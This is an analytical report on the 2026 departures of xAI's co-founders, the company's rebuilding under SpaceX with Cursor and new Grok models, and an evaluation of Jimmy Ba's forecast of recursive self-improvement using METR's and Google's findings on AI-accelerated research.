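By mid-March only Kroiss and Nordeen remained. On Wednesday 25 March, Business Insider reported that Kroiss had told people he was leaving, according to *Elon Musk's last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026). He had run pre-training for years and the coding group for about six weeks. He gave no public reason, and it is unclear whether the auditors had criticized his work. But Musk's February chart listed him as head of coding, which made him an obvious person to hold responsible for a product that Musk said was behind.

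Nordeen's exit on Friday 27 March surprised people inside the company. He was a close friend of Musk's cousin James and had helped with the Twitter takeover in 2022. A former colleague called him "Musk's handler" and told Kay, "I thought he'd go down with the ship." xAI abruptly cut off his access to its systems, and he disappeared from a group chat that included Musk and hundreds of engineers. He later posted a photograph of a hiking trail, captioned "Touching some grass".

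Nordeen's sudden loss of access, like Wu's, is weak evidence of dismissal. But he posted no farewell and his colleagues had no warning, which makes dismissal somewhat more likely. The complaints about coding do not explain his exit, because he did not build models. He was Musk's operations aide, and Musk may have had less use for him once people from SpaceX and Tesla were helping to run xAI.

Musk wrote on X that he regretted very few of the departures, according to The Asia Business Daily. Kay read one of his posts as suggesting that he had fired the co-founders. As in February, Musk had an interest in giving that impression before the stock-market listing.

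### Epochal

On 24 November 2026, three of the five, Zhang, Dai and Kroiss, launched Epochal, which trains AI to forecast events. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Zhang had put in $100 million of his own money. The figure comes from an unnamed source, and Epochal would not discuss its funding. The company has hired people from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026).

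Epochal's first product, Time Portal, is for training models to forecast. The natural way to train them is to ask about past events, because the answers are known and a computer can score thousands of attempts at once, but an agent that can search today's web will look up what happened. Time Portal gives the agent the web as it stood at a chosen moment in the past 30 years, from an archive of more than a trillion pages. The agent works on a simulated computer whose clock, software and downloads match that date, so that nothing reveals the real date.

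To test it, Epochal had agents forecast 347 open questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where people bet on future events. Some weeks later, it gave the same questions to agents inside Time Portal, set to the original date. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. This is good evidence that the archive works for recent questions, because any leaked pages from after that date would have moved the second set towards the true outcomes.

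It is not evidence that the forecasts were accurate, since an agent can make the same mistake twice. Older questions are also harder to use as a fair test. A model trained on text from 2025 may produce the winner of the 2024 American election from its training data, even without web access. Epochal can avoid this by asking only about events after the model's training data ends, but then it can use only a small part of its 30-year archive. It has not disclosed how it gathered the archive or whether it has licences for the pages.

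Zhang and Kroiss evidently stayed on good terms, even though one of them had taken the blame for a product that the other was supposed to run. At the merger price, Zhang's $100 million was about 0.04% of xAI, so even a founder with a small stake could pay for a new laboratory. The three chose a subject away from the centre of the contest with OpenAI and Anthropic, where xAI had spent three years trying to catch up.

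### February in the light of March

More founders left in March, which made one of the reasonable explanations for Wu's and Ba's exits less likely. In mid-February, it had been plausible that the two men were tired and rich and decided to go when their shares became easy to sell, while Musk carried on with the founders who suited a larger company.

Zhang's departure is the main reason to think that pressure from Musk explains why he, Wu and Ba left better than a planned handover does. Musk promoted Zhang during 2025 and gave him more to run, but then became unhappy with a product and took away his main duties, and Zhang announced that he was leaving. In February, a planned handover could still explain why Wu and Ba had reportedly lost duties while Musk was unhappy with Grok, but Zhang was the third founder to leave in the same way within five weeks.

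The accounts of Zhang's exit and of the tensions around Ba both come from the Financial Times, so they are not fully independent. The account of Zhang's exit relies on two unnamed people. Kay separately reports that Wu's and Ba's roles had narrowed, and that Musk had privately expressed frustration with Imagine and Macrohard. Neither outlet quoted a founder on the record.

The Next Web argued instead that researchers who left a company worth $250 billion, with access to SpaceX's resources, must have been leaving over organization rather than money or machines. It also said that Musk's admission about the product vindicated their decision. The audit and the constant changes of leader support the point about organization. But the argument assumes that all eleven chose to leave. The Financial Times had reported in the previous fortnight that Musk was pushing founders out, and a founder's dismissal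 is not evidence of whether the job was worth keeping.

Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert, told Kay that founders who leave before a listing either think the shares are overpriced and are cashing out or have lost faith in the management. This explanation also omits dismissal, which Elson addressed separately. He thought that any control Musk gained by firing founders would not make up for the talent he lost.

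Pay at rival companies probably mattered less to the founders than to their staff. The Next Web reports that Meta had offered top researchers up to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. A founder with 0.1% of xAI would have been earning shares worth about $60 million a year at the merger price. Someone with a larger stake would have taken a pay cut by moving, unless those shares had already vested. None of the last five is known to have left for a rival's offer, and three started a company with one founder's money.

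The March reports also give little support to the idea that founders left over safety. The complaints that reached reporters that month were about coding, workload and morale. The Asia Business Daily correctly observes that the exits sped up after the scandal over sexualized images and around the time of the merger, but so much happened at xAI that winter that the timing fits almost any explanation.

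### Founder losses at other laboratories

Founders often leave AI companies, so xAI's losses mean little without a comparison. Dividing the number of exits by the total years the founders served gives a rate of exits per founder-year. This is fairer than comparing the share of founders who have left, because founders of older companies have had more time to leave. If four founders each stay for three years and one then leaves, the rate is 1 ÷ 12, or about 0.08 exits per founder-year.

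This table compares five laboratories on 10 February 2026, the day Ba resigned. It leaves out the founder then running each company: Musk, Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Mira Murati at Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence. The founder-years are approximate, and xAI's are counted from its incorporation in March 2023.

| Laboratory | Started | Other founders | Had left | Founder-years | Exits per founder-year |
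|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 0.17 |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | 6 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | 0.68 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.37 |

On the day newspapers began reporting that half of xAI's founders had left, its departure rate was close to OpenAI's and well below that of Thinking Machines, which lost Andrew Tulloch to Meta in October 2025 and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz to OpenAI in January 2026. Several founders appear in the table more than once. Sutskever, John Schulman and Musk are among OpenAI's eight exits, and each went on to found another company on the list.

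The numbers are small, and most of the differences could be chance. If founders leave at random, a true rate anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.45 exits per founder per year could produce xAI's six exits in 29 founder-years. For Thinking Machines the range is roughly 0.14 to 2, so its founders may have been no more likely to leave than xAI's. The real uncertainty is wider because founders do not leave independently. Zoph and Metz left together, and Wu and Ba may have influenced each other.

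Anthropic is the one clear exception. At xAI's rate, about six departures would be expected over its six other founders' combined 30 years of service, and the chance of seeing none would be around 0.2%. High founder turnover is therefore common at AI laboratories but not inevitable. Anthropic's founders had mostly worked together at OpenAI and left it as a group, which may have helped them stay together, whereas Musk recruited his cofounders from several employers.

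xAI's next seven weeks have no parallel in the table. The last five founders served about 160 days between them after 10 February, or 0.44 founder-years. At the earlier rate, one would expect 0.09 exits in that time, and there were five.

OpenAI is the best comparison because it started with a team of nearly the same size. By late 2018, when it was as old as xAI was in February 2026, it had lost six of the ten founders in the table, compared with six of eleven at xAI. The other four OpenAI founders, Sutskever, Schulman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba, stayed for at least another five years.

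## The company without its founders, April to December 2026

On 10 April 2026, two weeks after the last co-founder left, Musk appointed Michael Nicolls president of xAI. Nicolls was a senior vice president at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. His appointment, which followed the audit in March, put a SpaceX manager in charge of the laboratory's daily operations. It strengthened SpaceX's control of xAI but did not replace the researchers who had left. Anthony Armstrong, the finance chief, left in the same shake-up after about six months in the job.

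More than 50 Grok researchers and engineers left after the merger, and Meta and Thinking Machines hired some of them, The Information reports. Thinking Machines had itself lost three founders by then. In May xAI laid off about ten more people and restructured the Grok team, its third reorganization since February.

### An option on Cursor

Musk also looked for help outside the company. On 21 April SpaceX announced a deal with Cursor, which makes a code editor that lets programmers hand work to AI models. SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay it $10 billion for their joint work.

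Even xAI's employees could see that Grok was weak at coding. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that the company's programmers often used Anthropic's Claude instead. Employees had blamed Grok's training data, and a code editor is a good place to collect better data. It can record whether a programmer accepts, rewrites or deletes each edit an AI makes, and a laboratory can train a model on millions of these choices.

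That month, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" used distillation of OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. He said AI companies generally did this to each other. The distillation was another case of the copying that two former employees had complained about.

### Colossus for rent

In May SpaceX agreed to lease Anthropic the entire capacity of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre where xAI had trained Grok. Krietzberg's article *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* reports that Musk had called Anthropic "evil" less than three months earlier. It values the deal at up to $4 million a year, evidently a slip for $4 billion, since the investor Cathie Wood expected SpaceX to take in at least $5 billion a year from renting out Colossus. Either $4 billion or $5 billion would exceed the combined 2025 revenue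 of xAI and X, which was $3.2 billion.

The deal made commercial sense because xAI was using only about 11% of its chips' capacity, and the chips Anthropic rented would bring in money whether or not xAI's engineers could keep them busy. Grok also had few paying customers. In a survey of 260,000 Americans, 0.174% paid for Grok and 6% paid for ChatGPT. Monthly downloads of the Grok app had fallen by more than half since January, when they peaked at 20 million.

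But Anthropic was the company Musk most needed to catch in coding. It had been short of computing power and rationing use of its models, and it loosened the limits as soon as it announced the deal. Krietzberg asked whether xAI was giving up on the most advanced models. Tejas Dessai, a research director at the fund manager Global X, thought instead that SpaceX was "doubling down on what is working for them". The company released three new models in the next four months, so it had not given up, but it had found a business that did not depend on how good Grok was.

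That same month, Musk announced that xAI would no longer be a separate company. Grok and X became SpaceX's AI division, which took the name SpaceXAI in July. The division changed its name to SpaceXSI in October, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

### What SpaceX told investors

On 20 May, SpaceX published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the division containing xAI and X had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter, about a third less than Twitter alone had once made in a quarter. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) puts the division's operating loss for the same quarter at $2.5 billion. Revenue was close to the 2025 quarterly average of $0.8 billion, but the loss was more than half again as large as the 2025 average of $1.6 billion.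 These figures predate the Anthropic lease.

Eleven of xAI's twelve founders had left, but SpaceX described staff losses in general terms. In its section on risks, it listed "changes in personnel", along with restructurings and acquisitions, as part of integrating the businesses it had bought, a process it called "inherently complex, costly and time-consuming".

Some investors objected in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. They argued that the departures, and Musk's statement that he was rebuilding xAI, might call for an impairment test, which checks whether a company can still expect to recover an asset's recorded value. If it can't, the company must write the asset down and report a loss. SpaceX had not discussed whether it considered such a test for xAI.

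The complaint was reasonable, though the sum at stake was probably far below xAI's $250 billion merger price. Companies under the same owner normally merge at the values already in their books, and much of xAI's recorded value was in data centres, which another company was now paying to use. The departures had mostly damaged xAI's ability to build good models, little of which appears in company accounts.

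SpaceX was more specific about its dependence on Musk. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), the company called him the "driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success" and disclosed that it had no key-person insurance on him, which would pay the company if it lost him. SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, adds that Musk's shares let him choose the board, and that SpaceX would use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules. Outside shareholders would be unable to stop him from reorganizing the AI business again.

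Investors still bought the shares when SpaceX listed on 12 June, in the largest listing ever. SpaceX had told them that 93% of its potential market, which it estimated at $28.5 trillion, was in AI, so some of the share price must have reflected hopes for Grok and the data centres. It is impossible to tell how much, because each share also included a stake in Starlink, the only profitable division.

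### LeCun's verdict

Within a week of the listing, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told CNBC that xAI was "kind of a failure, frankly", because its founding team had left. TechSpot reports that he also thought Musk had treated the previous team badly and would now find it very hard to hire top researchers. LeCun thought Musk was renting out computers because he had no other way to recover their cost.

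LeCun had a rival company to promote, AMI Labs, which is built on his belief that language models are the wrong approach. His reason was also weak, because OpenAI had lost eight of Sam Altman's ten co-founders and still made some of the world's best models. His point about hiring was better. Musk had hired two people from Cursor in March, but he was about to acquire the rest of its staff by buying the company.

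### Two months of fast progress

SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor four days after the listing. It paid the $60 billion in its own shares, roughly 3.4% of the company at the listing price, and completed the purchase on 14 August. The price was almost twelve times the $5.1 billion that xAI and X had spent on research and development in 2025. SpaceX gained a popular product and a coding team as well as data. Michael Truell of Cursor became chief product officer of the AI division.

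On 28 June Musk wrote that SpaceX would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*. This promise can serve as a test of the rebuilt company's speed.

The first, Grok 4.5, arrived in early July. Musk said it had 1.5 trillion parameters (Free Press Journal, *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*). It was also the first model the company trained with Cursor's help, according to Moon (2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.6 followed in August and Grok 4.7 in September.

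| Model | Released by | Weeks since the last one | Intelligence Index, August version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 30 April | | 38 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 10 | 56 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 5 | 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 6 | Not tested on this version |
| Grok 4.8 | Not out by 6 December | 11 and counting | |

The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), which gives the last score and the gains that led up to it. They are comparable only with one another. Grok 4.3 scored 53 at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026), but 38 by August because the testers had made the index harder.

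Grok gained 23 points in 15 weeks. In the eight months before March, it had gained 6 points on an easier version of the test. Eight weeks after LeCun called the company a failure, Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. It cost $6 per million tokens of output, against $25 for Opus 5, and finished long office tasks in about half as many steps. These results are the best evidence that Musk's rebuilding worked.

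The reorganization may not account for most of the gain. Of the 23 points, 18 came with Grok 4.5, the first model developed with Cursor's help. The model's size may also have contributed, since larger models usually score higher. Fewer layers of management could have helped xAI make those changes quickly, but the company could have trained a bigger model or bought better data while its founders were still there.

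### "Fallen behind"

Around 15 August, days after Grok 4.6 came out, Musk addressed Cursor's staff for the first time. Five unnamed insiders told The Information that he described Tesla and SpaceX as dominant in their fields and said his AI company had "fallen behind". The publication paraphrased him as saying that he wasn't used to losing and that Grok desperately needed to catch up. Pearl notes that Musk also praised Anthropic.

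Although Grok's score was only two points below the top, he spoke gloomily, partly to motivate new employees. He may have been thinking of customers, since Grok was much further behind in winning them than on any test. He also said that AI would become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did.

The purchase also caused problems. Cursor's customers use models from several laboratories, and in August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, citing "our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". OpenAI dropped the restriction on 2 December. Forty-five Cursor employees had left since April, but the company was hiring quickly and its total staff had grown.

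### Grok 4.7

Grok 4.7, released on 21 September, was still the company's newest model in early December. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the company attributes the improvement to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours to complete. It published these results:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
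|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long coding tasks (CursorBench 4.0) | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Chip and circuit design (EEBench) | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Long command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Legal work (Harvey) | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Clinical reasoning (HealthBench) | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
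| Long office projects (AA-Briefcase, rating) | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |

Grok 4.7 came first in two of the seven tests and second in four. Companies choose which tests to publish, but this table is fairly candid, since SpaceXAI owned Cursor and still reported that a rival had won on Cursor's own test. The choice of rivals was more favorable to Grok 4.7, because the main table left out GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model by then. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, points out that SpaceXAI included Astra in a few separate comparisons, where Grok 4.7 did better on a test of professional work and worse on chip design.

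Musk had predicted that Grok would catch up in coding by the middle of the year, but in late September it still trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by more than five points on CursorBench.

Grok 4.7 also had new safeguards, so someone at the company was working on refusals again. SpaceXAI reported that the model let through 3.3% of risky requests on HackerBench, the company's own test of malicious hacking requests, and had the top score on an outside company's biosafety test. The biosafety result is stronger evidence because the test was not SpaceXAI's own.

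### The autumn delay and the Imagine layoffs

The monthly releases stopped after September. Musk had said in mid-September that Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish training within the week. It didn't enter reinforcement learning until 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). One reason Musk gave for the delay was a rewrite of the company's software. Engineers had replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used packages for training and running models, with their own programs in C and C++. These languages give programmers closer control of the hardware, which could help a company that had been wasting most of its chips' capacity. The team had also extensively revised its post-training examples.

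Both changes might help later, but they put the company behind schedule. Musk then promised a limited release followed by one or two weeks of refinement, and missed that date too. Grok 4.8 was still not generally available on 6 December (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*). The company had released three of the five monthly models due from July to November, and it is unclear whether it had trained Grok 4.6 from scratch, since that model came only five weeks after Grok 4.5.

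*Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, in The Information, reported that the company also laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine in November, most of the team. Imagine was one of the four groups Musk had set up in February, a structure he presented as the remedy for xAI's growing pains. Little of that structure lasted until the end of the year. Macrohard, another of the four, had stalled within weeks, and by November the company had Cursor as well as its own coding group.

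### Grok on a harder index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. It gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability, and most of it now uses questions or answers that the testers keep private so that laboratories can't train on them. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places.

| Model | Company | Score, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
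| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXSI | 50 at most, perhaps about 40 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |

The announcement gives no total for Grok 4.7, but Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so no Grok model can have scored more than that. The estimate of 40 starts from Grok 4.6, which has a score of 31 in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, well below the median of 43 for models in its price range. That score dates from after the launch of Grok 4.7 and probably comes from version 5. On the six tests in SpaceXAI's table that use percentages, Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 by an average of 8.7 points:

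- (5.9 + 5.8 + 11.0 + 17.7 + 3.8 + 8.2) ÷ 6 ≈ 8.7
- 31 + 8.7 ≈ 40

This estimate would put Grok 4.7 about 18 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. It could easily be wrong by several points, because only one of those six tests is part of the index, but even the maximum of 50 would leave a gap of 8 points.

Grok 4.6 had been two points from the lead in August. The change came partly from rivals releasing better models after that, but the older index had also understated the gap. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.6 completed 88.4% of the tasks, level with the best models. When nearly every leading model can do most of a test, their scores bunch together at the top. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, Grok 4.6 completed 20.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3%, although the two had tied on the August index. Grok had therefore caught up more on tasks that the best models could already do than on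 long, difficult ones.

Between April and September the company released better models more often than xAI had under its founders, and for a few weeks it was close to the leading developers. It did not keep up that pace, and by Musk's own ratings it was no longer catching up. In mid-September he rated Grok 4.7 about level with Claude Opus 5, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Opus 5 had been out for at least six weeks when Grok 4.7 appeared. Musk expected Grok 4.9 to match the best models of September and thought Grok 5 might beat every other model. Asked later how Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5, he replied, "Not as good". Artificial Analysis had tested Opus 5.5 by 27 October, and almost six weeks later Grok 4.8 was still unfinished.

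## Jimmy Ba's forecast of self-improving AI and how it stands

In his farewell post of 10 February 2026, Jimmy Ba predicted that recursive self-improvement loops would "likely go live in the next 12mo" and that "100x productivity" was coming. The first prediction, which The Decoder singled out when it reported his exit, runs until 10 February 2027, so 67 days remained on 5 December 2026. The second has no deadline. Ba named no laboratory in either prediction, so a success anywhere would count.

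Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which in turn does that research better. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, a mathematician who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could set off an "intelligence explosion". People now use the term loosely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, while the head of Google DeepMind applies it to AI that helps researchers do so. Ba did not define it, and his forecast has at least three possible readings:

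- AI writes much of a laboratory's code. This had already happened when he wrote.
- AI measurably speeds up a laboratory's research. This is disputed, with fairly good evidence for it at Anthropic and conflicting statements from Google.
- AI runs the research cycle without people. No laboratory is known to have reached this point.

"Go live" suggests something that had not yet started, which counts against the first reading. It doesn't clearly imply the third, since a loop can run with people involved.

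### Code written by AI

AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers reviewed the code. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged at Anthropic, up from a few per cent before February 2025. On this reading, Ba was right but was describing something already happening, since AI was writing about half of Google's new code months before he posted.

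The share of code is also a poor measure of the pace of research. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Besides writing code, a laboratory has to decide which experiments to run, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean.

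### What a hundredfold gain would take

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If p is the share of the work that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, the whole job becomes S times faster:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 100 times faster. Then S = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 1.98, so the researcher gets through the whole job only about twice as fast. The other half takes as long as before and now fills nearly all the time. The table gives the overall speed-up for other values:

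| Share of the work sped up | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A hundredfold gain requires AI to speed up at least 99% of the work, and 99% is enough only if that part then takes no time at all. A researcher who works 50 hours a week would have to finish the same work in 30 minutes, including all meetings, decisions and waiting. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Claude produced code faster than people could review it, so review became the new bottleneck.

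Some single tasks come close to Ba's figure. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Claude took the whole month, it worked about 48 times as fast. Another time, it found the cause of crashing training jobs in two hours instead of two to three days, which is 8 to 12 times as fast if a working day has eight hours. The company chose which examples to publish.

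The fixes also show a limit of Amdahl's law, which assumes that the work to be done stays the same. Nobody at Anthropic would have spent four years on those errors, so fixing them was worth less than four years of an engineer's time, and calling it a 48-fold gain in productivity overstates the gain. The same assumption can also lead to underestimates. Turing Post points out that when implementation takes less effort, previously impractical experiments become worth trying, and one of those could matter more than the work it replaces.

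Surveys of staff cover the whole job. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found that developers can overestimate such gains. By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting that they produced about 12 times as much. That figure is probably too high, and it is still only about an eighth of what Ba forecast.

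### The pace of research at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of the second reading is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

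METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

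The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a correction, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 understates its progress.

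A faster pace does not by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on the Epoch index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method apparently caused that speedup before AI was doing much research. The speedup falls at the start of METR's comparison period, so the recent doubling comes on top of it.

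METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its previous rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though METR thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

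Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question here, which is how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Anthropic's statements moved towards METR's figure. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added in a private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator.

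The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it in a danger threshold. The company meets the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November, it said in its share-sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this condition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already passed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had reasons to overstate or understate its pace, since faster progress appeals to investors but also triggers the company's own warning.

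### How fast the researchers would have to be

Ba wrote about productivity, while METR measured how quickly models improve, and the two can differ widely. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in three steps how much faster researchers must be working if the pace of progress has doubled.

1. A model's ability depends on its training compute and on its algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to make up the whole difference. Suppose each had supplied half of past progress, or 0.5 units a year. To reach 2 units with compute still supplying 0.5, algorithms must supply 1.5, three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
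2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows as before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling it therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. Cotra settles on about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

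This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is encouraging, but the model is very simple and the staff may be overestimating the gain.

Under the same model, if researchers became 100 times as productive, as Ba forecast, they would find better algorithms √100 = 10 times as fast. Compute would still contribute 0.5 units, so AI models would improve at 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times the old pace, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

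### Google's two accounts

Google came to the opposite conclusion in October. Its safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, "but humans remain involved".

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The term covered AI helping people to design models, tune settings, generate training data and find faults (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran on its own.

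Both accounts describe AI doing parts of the work under human direction. They are also partly compatible, since AI could help release several versions of a model in five weeks without making the best one improve faster. But they disagree about how much that help matters. The October report deserves somewhat more weight because it is a formal risk assessment, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking to a newspaper shortly after a run of product launches. He may also have been describing gains that came after the report.

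METR's finding and Google's could both be right, because the laboratories may use AI differently or have different bottlenecks. On the second reading, Ba's forecast requires only one laboratory to succeed, so Google's result does not refute it. He is probably right about Anthropic, although the range of estimates and the redactions make this uncertain.

### Research without people

AI still depended on people to choose its research problems in 2026. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Turing Post describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

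One of Anthropic's experiments came closer to a complete cycle. In April the company reported giving a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours and used about $18,000 of computing.

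The agents designed every experiment themselves, but they had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two researchers would have had in a normal week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring guide, which AI would have to do in a laboratory without human researchers. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation, using 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. It picked the model's idea in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it picked the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

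These abilities are changing quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR had earlier estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Results from April may therefore understate what December's models can do.

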